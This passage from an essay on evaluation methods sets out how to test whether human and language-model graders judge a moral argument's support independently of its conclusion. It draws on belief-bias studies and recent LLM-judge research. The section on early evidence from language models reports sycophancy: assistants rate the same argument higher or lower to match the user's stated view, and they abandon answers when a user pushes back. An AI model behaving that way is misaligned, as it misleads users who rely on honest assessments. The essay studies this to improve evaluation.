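| In favour of buying | Opposite of C | 7 | 3 |
| In favour of buying | C | 4 | 8 |

Swapping the conclusion of the original argument lowers both graders' scores, by 7 and 5 points, so both pass the test. Only the support grader passes on the argument in favour of buying, where the swap lowers its score from 7 to 4 but raises the other grader's from 3 to 8.

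Averaging the two changes in score also separates the effect of support from the effect of opinion. The support grader's drops of 7 and 3 average 5. Liking C made one drop larger and the other smaller by the same amount, so its effect cancels out. The other grader's drop of 5 and rise of 5 average zero.

### Accepting believable conclusions

Psychologists have used a similar four-way design for decades, with syllogisms instead of moral arguments. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises about how categories overlap. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic syllogisms with believable or unbelievable conclusions and asked whether each conclusion followed. The researchers told the students to assume that what they read was true, so the question was about support.

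One set of premises was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people don't believe. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although that is obviously true, because the premises could hold even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. Changing the conclusion from the unbelievable one to the believable one therefore removes the support.

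The table shows how often students said that the conclusion followed.

| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Follows, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Doesn't follow, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Doesn't follow, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions just as often whether or not they followed from the premises. They were also twice as likely to accept a believable conclusion that didn't follow as an unbelievable one that did. This tendency is called belief bias. Some students in the second experiment saw only the premises, without the news-style passages around them, and were just as biased. The third experiment put more emphasis on logical necessity, but belief still had a large effect.

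The students did take logic into account. It made a difference of 38 to 49 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable, but less when the conclusion was believable. Evans and colleagues offered three explanations for the smaller difference.

- People might accept a conclusion they agree with and only check the logic when they disagree. Psychologists call this selective scrutiny.
- People might misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. When the premises neither prove nor contradict a conclusion, they fall back on what they already believe.
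- The materials might have been lopsided. Other students rated the believable statements close to the top of a seven-point scale, but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle.

Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, treat selective scrutiny and misunderstood necessity as the two main explanations of belief bias. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* offers another, based on how long people look at the problems. It proposes that people process logic and belief in parallel, notice conflicts between them, and need time to resolve them. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the belief bias effect with ROCs*, argue that belief mostly changes how willing people are to answer "valid", rather than how well they distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones.

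This dispute matters for support tests because graders who stop checking once they agree with a conclusion may not notice a missing premise. A vegetarian, for example, may not notice that P1 has gone. If belief only makes graders more generous, their scores should still drop when the tester deletes P1. The tester can distinguish these cases by deleting an essential premise from both arguments in a stance pair. A grader who notices the deletion only in the argument whose conclusion they reject is scrutinising selectively.

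The order in which people consider the parts of an argument may also matter. According to *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, the students in the 1983 experiments who referred to the conclusion first tended to be influenced by belief, while those who referred to the premises first reasoned better. In the second experiment, 24 of the 29 students who correctly accepted an unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises when explaining their answer aloud, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. Evans and colleagues recognised that some of these explanations may have been rationalisations. It would be easy to show graders the farming premises before any conclusion and check whether this reduces the effect of their opinions.

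### Judging evidence by where it leads

Moral and political questions give people more reason to care about the answer. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave students descriptions of invented studies, some finding that the death penalty deters crime and others finding that it doesn't. Students readily accepted a study's methods when they liked its result, but criticised the same methods when they disliked the result.

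Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, repeated this with brain scans. In one experiment, 150 Americans read a newspaper article about an invented study in which violent offenders watched a video of either an execution or an inmate in solitary confinement. Half read that the execution video affected a part of the brain related to impulsiveness, which a researcher took as evidence of deterrence. The others read that it made no difference, and that the researcher concluded the opposite. In a second experiment, 149 people read about brain scans that either did or didn't indicate that second-trimester fetuses feel pain.

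Readers answered ten questions about the study and about neuroscience in general. In both experiments, they rated the neuroscience more highly when the result fit their existing view. The interaction between existing view and result accounted for about 6% of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings for the death penalty and about 12.5% for abortion.

The finding and the conclusion changed together in these articles, so they are stance pairs and have the same matching problem as the farming arguments. The abortion article told readers that most people think abortion should be illegal if the fetus feels pain. In the no-pain version, a pro-choice campaigner concluded that second-trimester abortions should be legal. That doesn't follow, because there might be other reasons to prohibit them.

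The mismatch probably doesn't explain the results. If one article had been better argued, both sides should have tended to prefer it, but opponents and supporters of abortion preferred opposite versions. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference between the two versions overall, either.

The ratings don't settle the question of support, because they were mainly about whether to believe the evidence. They covered, for example, how scientific the study was and whether other researchers could reproduce it.

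Keith Stanovich and Richard West came closer to measuring support. In *Reasoning independently of prior belief and individual differences in actively open-minded thinking* (1997), they asked people for their opinions on social and political issues. They then told the same people to set those opinions aside and rate arguments about the issues by a fictional character called Dale. Stanovich and West compared the ratings with experts' ratings of the same arguments and with each person's opinions to estimate how far each person's scores followed argument quality and how far they followed agreement with Dale. A tester could do the same for a grader who scores many arguments, although the experts might also favor their own side.

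Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people much against own-side bias. In *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability* (2007), Stanovich and West tested over 1,400 university students and found little evidence that those with higher cognitive ability were less biased. The students judged disputed factual claims that bore on their own habits or identity, such as claims about smoking, so the study isn't direct evidence about grading arguments.

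### Early evidence from language models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that the language models they tested showed belief bias: they were more likely to treat a syllogism as valid if its conclusion was believable. *BiasScope* (2026), which looks for biases in model graders, lists a version of this problem as "fallacy-oversight bias". A grader with this bias gives high scores to correct conclusions reached by flawed reasoning and undervalues valid reasoning that leads to incorrect ones.

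The user's opinion can also affect a model's assessment of an argument. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked AI assistants for feedback on short arguments. Feedback on the same argument was more positive when the user claimed to like it and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. This test differs from a conclusion swap or a stance pair because the premises and conclusion both stay the same. The premises therefore support the conclusion to the same degree, so a score for support shouldn't change.

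These models are now several generations old. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested later ones, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as medicine and logic. After a model answered, they showed it another model's reasoning for a different answer, either as a reply from the user or side by side with its own answer for it to judge between the two.

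The models adopted the other answer more often when it came from the user. Detailed reasoning in the user's reply made them more likely to give way, even when the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Casual replies like "Are you sure?" also swayed them more than formal criticism did. Deferring to a user can be reasonable, since the user may know something the model doesn't, but it is a poor way to score an argument. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) found that sycophancy remained a problem on moral questions even after a model was rewarded for arguing well. A tester should present the farming argument as a third party's text, without hinting at what the person asking thinks of it.

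### Stance pairs for model graders

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct recent test of stance in model graders. It uses questions on which people disagree, including 143 moral dilemmas. One is whether a patient should undergo a procedure that would paralyse them but save four others from paralysis. Each of five models wrote up to 100 words in favour of each answer, and another copy of the same model judged the two responses. The judge either scored each response from 0 to 10 or compared them directly, with ties allowed.

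When the models answered the questions themselves, they often called the matter debatable, but they were much more likely to pick a side when judging two responses against each other. When they scored the responses separately, some models became more neutral on moral dilemmas and others less. The judges' explanations often favoured saving the greater number of lives, and some promoted vegetarianism for its health and environmental benefits. A model that promotes vegetarianism might well prefer the farming argument to the opposing one.

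Radharapu and colleagues reasonably treat these choices as a loss of neutrality, but a judge of arguments should pick a side when one response is better argued. The researchers limited the length of the responses and used another copy of the model to stop either side from conceding, but they don't report checking that the two sides were equally well supported. They also asked the judges to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, which all go beyond support.

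Two further results are hard to interpret. When GPT-4o judged bare answers such as "Yes" and "No", it scored both very low and showed almost no preference between them. It may have had no preference until it saw reasons, or the scores may have been too low to show one. In debates, each judge model declared a similar percentage of ties whichever models were debating. Radharapu and colleagues infer that judges keep their initial stance regardless of the arguments. But a judge could declare ties equally often in two sets of debates and still favour different sides in the rest.

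Having one model write both arguments may create its own imbalance, because the model may argue one side better than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive (2025)* found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. Yet a model judge tended to rate the arguments *against* the debaters' beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but they may be small.

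Radharapu and colleagues tested five models, all from 2024 or earlier, so newer graders may behave differently. The design would be more informative with human-matched arguments and a question specifically about support.

### Telling a grader to ignore stance

An obvious remedy is to tell the grader not to let the conclusion affect its score. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, did this while adapting a model's advice to suit people with different values. They used GPT-4o to score the logic of the advice from 1 to 5. They told it not to reward advice for being kind, cautious or conventional, and not to penalise it for being uncomfortable. The instructions also included a question to consider before scoring: "Would I give the same score if this reasoning supported a different normative stance?"

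That question is meant for a stance pair, where the answer should be yes. But a grader could also take it to mean attaching the same reasons to the opposite recommendation, which is a conclusion swap, where the answer should be no. A clearer wording would be "Would I give the same score to an equally good argument for the opposite recommendation?"

Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't give the judge matched advice for opposite recommendations, which would have tested whether it followed its instructions. They compared its scores with those of 52 people, who rated 299 responses using the same instructions. People's scores averaged 4.01 and the judge's averaged 3.75, and both ranked the three tested methods of producing advice in the same order. The judge agreed with people (kappa 0.21) more than people agreed with one another (kappa 0.10), but both levels of agreement were low.

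There is some evidence that the judge didn't fully follow its instructions. When the researchers prompted the model to emphasise personal values such as achievement and independence, its advice averaged 3.68 for logic. Advice emphasising social values such as caring and tradition averaged 3.86. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge was penalising the values themselves. They point out that people rated advice from the most heavily adapted model much higher than the judge did, at 3.88 against 3.41.

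They may be right, but the adapted model might also argue less well for values that go against its original training. The researchers already have most of the material they need to test this. Each of their 1,501 scenarios comes with two short answers on opposite sides, written to be comparably defensible, and other models checked them for balance. If people confirmed that the pairs were well matched, the judge could score both sides, and a gap in favour of the social values would be much better evidence of bias.

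### When a bad conclusion counts against the premises

Letting the conclusion affect an argument's score can be defended, even though it looks like bias. Many moral philosophers use a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together, with neither always taking priority. If a plausible principle leads to a terrible conclusion, that is a reason to doubt the principle.

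A cattle farmer could apply this to the farming argument. If P2 has no exceptions, P1 to P3 together prove C, so C must be at least as probable as all three premises being true. If the farmer gives C a probability of 0.20 after careful thought about ordinary shopping, he can't consistently give the three premises together more than 0.20. He can then be confident that at least one premise is false without knowing which. If he considers the premises independent and equally likely, none can have a probability above about 0.58.

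The vegetarian gives C a much higher probability and has no such reason for doubt, so the two of them could reasonably give the same argument different overall scores. Similarly, readers with strong independent evidence that the death penalty doesn't deter crime would have had some reason to distrust a single brain-scan study suggesting that it does.

This defence applies to acceptability, because it gives the farmer a reason to doubt the premises. It doesn't show that they fail to support C, and it depends on his recognising that they do support it, since otherwise he could reject C and still accept all three premises. So acceptability, and therefore the overall score, may differ between the two sides of a stance pair, but relevance and sufficiency should stay the same. The defence also doesn't excuse the students who accepted invalid syllogisms, since they were told to take the premises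 as true.

The farmer has a better reply if P2 is a rule with exceptions. He could accept P1 to P3 and still say that C doesn't follow, because something about ordinary shopping makes it an exception. His confidence that shoppers do nothing wrong would then lower his score for sufficiency as well as for acceptability. Asking him to assume the premises are true doesn't help, because he already accepts them.

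In that case, the tester can ask which exception he has in mind. "People need to eat" is a reason others can assess, and P3's comparison of factory-farmed meat with the alternatives may already be an answer to it. "There must be one somewhere" might be a sensible reason to withhold belief in C, but it doesn't identify a fault in the argument as written.

The tester can also check how the farmer scores the same principle when it supports a conclusion he likes. A matching argument might say that dogfighting causes dogs intense suffering, that it is wrong to pay for such practices when one gains little, and that most spectators gain little, so most spectators ought not to pay to watch. If the farmer gives that argument 9 for sufficiency and the farming argument 4, he should explain the difference. If he says that food is a special case, the tester could try an argument against foie gras, which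 is also food.

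## Running the graders and calculating the result

For each argument, the tester now has three texts: the original, a damaged version without a supporting premise, and a control version with a harmless edit of similar size. The tester still has to decide how graders will score them and how to turn the scores into a result. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from studies of summaries, essays and answers to general questions. Only one experiment below used moral material, and it collected verdicts on dilemmas rather than scores for arguments.

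### Scoring texts separately or in pairs

Asking graders which of two versions is better supported can reveal a difference too small to move a score from 6 to 5. But graders who have to choose may also react to differences that don't matter.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured this with four models from the Llama and Qwen families. They recorded which of two answers a model preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its content. The rewritten answer then won about 35% of the time in direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when the grader scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

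They also tested pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well. Separate scores tied for 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the model, while direct comparisons tied for only 2% to 7%. Separate scoring also identified the answers that broke instructions, even when they sounded assertive, which a grader that gave every text the same score could not do. In direct comparisons, an assertive tone often hid the fault if the answer broke only one or two of the three instructions.

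*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. When two small OpenAI models scored the answers in each pair separately, the scores differed on average by 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, which could easily be chance. The models still chose winners when they compared the answers directly, and often changed their choice when asked again.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), which tested graders that read images as well as text, found that separate scoring was the steadiest method under harmless edits, but graders often mentioned an error without changing the score. In the 2024 experiment by Doddapaneni and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo missed the damage in 54% of factual answers when it scored them separately and 46% when it compared them with the originals. Adding detailed rules to the comparison raised the miss rate to 63%. Combining rules with an instruction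 about which quality to judge lowered it to 42%, but the model then failed to treat 28% of the harmless edits as equal to the original.

I would score each version separately for the main result, because the calculation below needs numbers, and add direct comparisons as a check. The most useful comparison is between the damaged version and the control version. Both are missing a sentence, so a grader can't get the answer right just by preferring the longer text.

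Graders should see each pair in both orders and be allowed to call a tie. If the order were random, a grader that always prefers the first text would choose the control version half the time, which looks like guessing. With both orders, it contradicts itself on every pair, so the tester can see that it is choosing by position. A version should count as the winner only if it wins in both orders. Tripathi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT models out of their experiment partly because those models' choices depended so much on the order.

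### Deciding who reads which version

If the same person scores both versions of the farming argument, a harsh marker is equally harsh to both. But someone who has just read the original may remember P1 and mentally fill it in when reading the damaged version. They may also notice the missing sentence, guess the purpose of the study and start looking for defects.

Giving the versions to different people avoids this but adds noise. Suppose people's scores for the same text have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5 points. The difference between two people's scores then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, even if the edit has no effect. Averaging the scores of five people per version reduces it to about 0.95.

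A good compromise is for each person to read many arguments but only one version of each.

| Readers | Farming argument | Second argument | Third argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Original | Damaged | Control |
| Group 2 | Damaged | Control | Original |
| Group 3 | Control | Original | Damaged |

A harsh marker in any group now lowers the scores of all three kinds of text. The tester can shuffle the arguments, mix in unrelated ones of varying quality, and ask at the end what people thought the study was about.

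Graders should also be blind, meaning they don't know which version they have or what result the tester expects. Labels such as "original" and "edited" would reveal the version, as would a visible gap where a sentence used to be. Anyone who talks to the graders should be blind too.

A model can score each version without having the others in its context if each one goes into a new conversation. The prompt should be identical apart from the argument.

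### Choosing the criteria and the number of scores

As with irrelevant additions, the tester should ask about support separately from overall quality, preferably in a new conversation to limit the halo effect.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *DHP Benchmark*, asked ten experts on language software which criterion each kind of damage should affect. They gave that criterion more weight when calculating how well a grader detected the damage. With these weights, Llama 3 8B did much worse on some damaged translations, because it had responded to the damage by lowering the wrong score.

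A model may also score the same text differently each time, because its output is partly random. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most reliable model on a set of general questions, but it gave the same judgement all three times in only 61% of cases. On summaries, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored coherence consistently but fluency inconsistently. A tester therefore can't assume that a grader will score support consistently because it scores another quality consistently.

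Averaging several scores reduces this randomness but leaves any bias in place. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that much of the variation between repeats came from the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the variation but hardly changed how harshly each model scored on average.

### Calculating the support-specific drop

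The main result of a support test is the drop in score after deleting a supporting premise, minus the drop after the control edit:

support-specific drop = (original − damaged) − (original − control) = control − damaged

Here each word stands for the score of that version. The original's score cancels out, so a tester with few graders could calculate the main result without it. The original's score is still worth collecting to measure how much the harmless edit lowered the score.

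Here is an invented example with 100 arguments and a seven-point scale.

| Version | Average score | Drop from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4 | |
| Damaged | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Control | 4.8 | 0.6 |

The support-specific drop is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 points. A tester without control edits would have reported a drop of 0.9 points, although two thirds of it was unrelated to support.

This assumes that the two edits do the same incidental harm. If deleting the premise also made the paragraph clumsier than the control edit did, some of the remaining 0.3 would be due to the clumsiness rather than the lost support.

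To find out how precise the figure is, the tester calculates the difference between the control and damaged scores for each argument. Suppose those 100 differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. Dividing by the square root of the number of arguments gives a standard error of 1.2 ÷ 10 = 0.12. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, from about 0.06 to 0.54.

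Zero is outside the interval, so the grader probably responds to support. But the interval includes drops too small to matter much on a seven-point scale. With only 25 arguments and the same spread, the interval would run from about −0.20 to 0.80, and the tester couldn't be confident that the drop was above zero.

Scoring more arguments narrows the interval more than scoring the same arguments repeatedly. Suppose the grader's randomness contributes 0.44 to the variance in this example (1.2² = 1.44). Averaging five scores for every text would narrow the interval from about ±0.24 to ±0.21. Scoring 500 different arguments once each would take the same number of scores and narrow it to about ±0.11. A tester who scored 100 arguments five times and analysed them as 500 separate arguments would also get roughly ±0.11, but that interval would be too narrow.

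Extra arguments take more work than extra scores, since somebody has to write, edit and check them. They also need to cover different topics. A single quirk of the grader may affect the scores of twenty arguments about factory farming, so they give less information than twenty on different topics.

### A grader that dislikes every edit

Some graders will lower the score after almost any edit, perhaps because each change makes polished writing a little rougher. Two other graders, also invented, provide a comparison with the one above.

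| Grader | Drop after deleting the premise | Drop after the control edit | Support-specific drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers every edited text | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| The grader above | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Ignores harmless edits | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Judged by the first column alone, the last grader is the least sensitive of the three. It is actually the most sensitive to support.

The tester can also create this pattern by accident by choosing arguments that the grader scored highly. Some of those scores will have been high by luck, so a second score would tend to be lower even without an edit. The tester should score the originals again after choosing them and use only the new scores.

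van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, provide real figures from moral material. They took 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four models decide who was at fault. Another model then edited the stories in several ways. (They didn't let that model judge, in case it favoured its own writing, and a tester should take the same precaution.)

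| Edit | What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Added a remark meant to shift blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Retold the story in the first or third person, without the forum's own language | 24.3% |

About one verdict in nine changed after a persuasive remark was added, but nearly 70% as many changed after surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. The difference is only 3.3 percentage points, so the first figure alone would overstate the effect of persuasion.

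The definitions make even that difference hard to interpret. The surface edits could remove any single short sentence, and one of them removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a story about body image, where those details might matter. Some of the persuasive remarks were evidence, such as the narrator's admission that they had reacted this way before, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that changing the verdict could be reasonable in such cases.

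The percentages also count changes in either direction. When narrators insisted they had done nothing wrong, the models blamed them more often, by 1.9 points. A persuasive remark that backfires therefore adds to the total just as a successful one does. The support-specific drop avoids this problem because increases in the score offset decreases.

### Comparing edits with no edit at all

Across three runs on unedited stories, the four models failed to give three identical verdicts for 8.3% of stories. van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the 7.5% rate of verdict changes after surface edits is largely within this normal variation.

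I think the comparison is too generous to the models. Three runs on each original story had more chances to produce differing verdicts than the single run on each edited story, which the researchers compared with the most common of the three original verdicts. A fourth run on the unedited story would be the fair comparison. If there were only two possible verdicts, that run would differ from the majority between a third and two thirds as often as the three runs differed among themselves, or for roughly 3% to 6% of stories. So the surface edits probably did have a small effect.

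GPT-4.1 shows this most clearly. Its three verdicts differed for only 3.9% of unedited stories, but surface edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts.

Changing the instructions changed more verdicts than most of the edits did. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts on a sample of unedited stories. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. The models also got different instructions for stories retold from another point of view, so the retelling may not account for all of the 24.3%. A support test should use the same prompt for every version, and the tester should repeat the test with at least one other prompt.

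### Counting right answers and false alarms

An average drop of 0.3 could mean that every argument lost a little or that a few lost a lot. The tester should therefore count how often the grader put the two edited versions in the right order. In the invented example, the results might be:

- the control version scored higher for 45 arguments;
- the versions tied for 30;
- the damaged version scored higher for 25.

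These numbers are compatible with an average score drop of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2, yet the grader scored the damaged version higher a quarter of the time. Ties need their own line in the results because the grader's accuracy would be 75% if they were counted as correct and 64% if they were left out.

A false alarm is a control edit that lowers the score. To interpret 50 false alarms in 100 control edits, the tester needs to know how often the score also falls when the grader scores the unedited original again. If it falls for 45 arguments, the grader is mostly inconsistent. If it falls for only five, the control edits are probably responsible, and the tester should check whether they were really harmless before blaming the grader.

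### Testing larger defects

A grader that tracks support should lower its score more when the argument loses more support. For the undecided reader in the earlier calculation, deleting P4 lowers the probability of C by 0.06, deleting P1 lowers it by 0.26 and deleting both lowers it by 0.36. The drops in the grader's score should follow the same order, though their sizes needn't match these numbers. Deleting two premises also removes more text than deleting one, so each deletion needs a control edit of the same length.

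Wang, Yuan and colleagues used minor and major damage in many of their tests. For example, they deleted 10 or 50 characters from a news summary, or shuffled two sentences or all of them. Each model scored the originals and the damaged texts separately, five times each at a temperature of zero, and the researchers averaged the scores. Repeats may add little at that temperature.

They analysed the results with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each text, the test subtracts the damaged version's score from the original's. It drops differences of zero and ranks the rest by size, ignoring sign. It then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the damage didn't affect the grader's scores, the two totals should be similar. If the positive total is much larger, the original usually scored higher, and by wider margins than when the damaged version did.

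The test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the damage had no effect. Wang, Yuan and colleagues converted it into a "discernment score" that equals 1 when p is 0.05 and rises as p gets smaller. Most of the models, all of which are now old, averaged above 1, and GPT-4-Turbo generally did best. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters scored noticeably lower than the larger ones on the kinds of damage they were worst at detecting.

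The discernment score doesn't measure how large the drop was. A grader that took a tenth of a point off all 100 damaged texts would get a tiny p-value and a very high discernment score, even though the difference would be too small to notice in practice.

The bigger problem for a support test is that every edit was meant to damage the text, so a grader that lowered its score after any edit would do extremely well. One edit reworded a sentence and inserted the new version after the original. This repetition is a fault in a summary, but it is much the same as restating P1, which leaves the support for C unchanged.

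The tester can use the same statistical method, the Wilcoxon test, to compare the control and damaged versions instead. The test would show whether the support-specific drop was consistent across arguments, and it would be less sensitive than the average to a few very large differences.

### Using more than one harmless edit

A control drop of 0.6 may depend on the particular edit. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with harmless changes such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. The models were answering questions rather than grading texts, but the same changes affected them very differently. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 5.0 percentage points and that of Claude 4.5 Opus by only 0.1.

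Several of the open-weight models (downloadable by anyone) did slightly better on the paraphrased questions. A language model had written the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its wording may have been easier for other models. This effect could also distort a support test. If a paraphrase raised the average score by 0.2, the control drop would be −0.2, and a raw drop of 0.9 would become a support-specific drop of 1.1. A control edit that deletes an unimportant sentence would avoid this.

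Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in each model's results came from differences in difficulty between questions and how much came from changes to the wording of the same question. Wording accounted for about half of the variation in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones.

A tester could do this by scoring, say, five harmless versions of every argument. The variance of the five scores, averaged over all the arguments, measures the effect of wording. The variance of the arguments' average scores measures how much the grader distinguishes between arguments. If the first variance is 0.5 and the second is 1.0, wording accounts for a third of the total.

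That share depends on which arguments the tester chooses. If they were all about equally good, even a slight sensitivity to wording would account for most of the variation, so the tester should report the variances as well as the percentage.

### What to report

- How many arguments there were, what they were about and how the tester chose them.
- The predictions, with evidence that the tester wrote them down before seeing any scores.
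- All versions of the arguments, and what the people who checked the edits said about them.
- The exact question and scale, and whether graders read one version at a time or compared two.
- For human graders, how many people read each version and how many guessed the purpose.
- For models, the exact version, prompt, temperature and number of runs.
- Average scores for the original, damaged and control versions.
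- The support-specific drop, with its confidence interval and the number of separate arguments behind it.
- How many arguments the grader put in the right order, tied or put in the wrong order.
- How often the score fell after a control edit, and after no edit.
- The drop for each size of defect, with its own control.
- Separate results for each control edit and each prompt, including any that reversed the finding.

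## Finding out why a grader passed or failed

If a grader gives the damaged and control versions of an argument the same score, the tester knows that the missing premise made no difference, but not why. The grader may have supplied the premise from memory, or agreed with the conclusion and stopped checking. A large drop in score can also mislead, because a grader that ignores support may still take off marks for a missing topic. The grader would react differently to further edits and instructions under each explanation, so another round of testing can usually tell them apart. Some of the evidence below comes from law exams, logic problems and peer review, but three of the studies used moral material.

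### Gap repair, enthymemes and charity

Gap repair, which Zhao and colleagues suspected in o3, can be hard to tell apart from good reading because people often leave premises out. "Bella is a dog, so she needs walking" depends on the unstated premise that dogs need walking. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Objecting to the missing premise here would be pedantic and would violate the principle of charity, under which readers interpret an argument in the strongest form that the text reasonably allows.

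By that principle, a grader who gives the farming argument the same score without P2 may just be a good reader. Writers leave out things their audience already accepts, because an argument that stated everything would be unreadable.

But the missing premise may be the one that most needs defending. A cattle farmer who grants that the animals suffer could still deny that paying for their suffering is wrong. If a vegetarian fills in P2 without noticing, the argument looks complete, although it never states the principle the farmer disputes. Readers can also fill the gap differently, and then they score different arguments instead of the one written. One might supply P2, and another the much stronger claim that it is wrong to make animals suffer at all for food.

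Whether to fill in a missing premise depends on what the score is for. Someone deciding whether to give up factory-farmed meat should use everything they know, including P1. A teacher may want to find out whether a student realised that the argument needed P2, and filling it in would hide that.

Experienced human graders don't agree on a policy either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), people and language models marked the same answers to Thai bar exam questions. One answer reached acceptable conclusions without naming Section 1023/1, the provision that decided the case. One examiner gave it 1 mark because of the omission. Another, who thought the provision was implicit in the reasoning, gave it 7, and a third gave it 8.

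The three models gave the answer 5.5 or 6. All of their explanations mentioned the omission, so the models had detected the gap and deducted little for it, rather than silently filling it in. Their marks were close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a mark near that. A tester who compared the models only with the average would think they had graded this answer well, and would miss the examiners' disagreement about how to read it.

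*LogicGraph* (2026) describes what may be a silent repair. A model's proof used two facts to reach a conclusion but left out the rule connecting them. A formal verifier, which checks each step mechanically, rejected the step, but the language-model graders accepted it. *LogicGraph* attributes this to a bias towards filling gaps. The graders may simply not have checked the step, though, and their verdicts alone don't show which happened.

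### Testing for gap repair

After the grader has scored the control and damaged versions in the usual way, the tester can ask it to list every premise it relied on and, for each, to quote the sentence that states it or write "not in the text". If the grader lists "factory farming causes intense suffering" and marks it as missing, it has probably filled in the missing premise itself.

A grader's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, so the tester should also have it score both versions again, in new conversations, under two different instructions:

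- **As written:** "Score only the support that the stated premises give. Do not add a premise, however obvious."
- **Best reconstruction:** "Add any premise that the author clearly takes for granted, then score the support in the completed argument."

The table shows the support-specific drop that three invented graders might give on a ten-point scale after the tester deletes P1.

| Grader | No special instruction | As written | Best reconstruction |
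|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the gap unless told not to | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Scores the text unless told to repair it | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Doesn't notice the gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top and bottom graders look identical in the usual test, but a clearer instruction would be enough for the top one, while the bottom one can't do the task even when told exactly what to do. Most arguments leave something unsaid, so telling a grader to judge an argument "as written" will probably make it stricter with every version. The tester should therefore compare the drops in score between versions, not the scores themselves.

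The tester could also make the repair harder by replacing factory farming throughout with an invented practice, say "Delling farming", about which the grader has no prior information. If deleting P1 lowers the score for Delling farming but not for factory farming, the grader has probably been supplying P1 from memory. The grader might still infer from P2 that Delling farming causes suffering, so a small drop wouldn't rule out gap repair.

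### Can models recover the missing parts of a moral argument?

In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) at the University of Connecticut's RIET lab and elsewhere tested a closely related skill. They took arguments from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on three families of moral theory, which focus on consequences, duties and character. They showed twelve models a passage with either an argument's premises or its conclusion, and asked for the other.

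The twelve models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51, where 1 means a model found everything in the answer key and added nothing else. All twelve recovered premises better than conclusions, by about 0.08 on average.

The format caused part of the difficulty, as models often gave three to six conclusions when the answer key had only one. In a follow-up with newer models, stating how many premises to find raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.51 to 0.66 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.52 to 0.68. A tester who asks a grader to list every premise it relied on should therefore expect the list to include some it never used. Stating the number would shorten the list, but it might also reveal that a premise is missing from the text. Comparing the grader's lists for the control and damaged versions would be safer.

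Kierans and colleagues also removed the source passage from the questions about conclusions. Scores barely fell, and some rose. In one condition, GPT-5.1's score went from 0.54 to 0.68. The researchers infer that the models knew these famous arguments from training. If so, the models could easily repair gaps in them, so a tester should avoid famous arguments.

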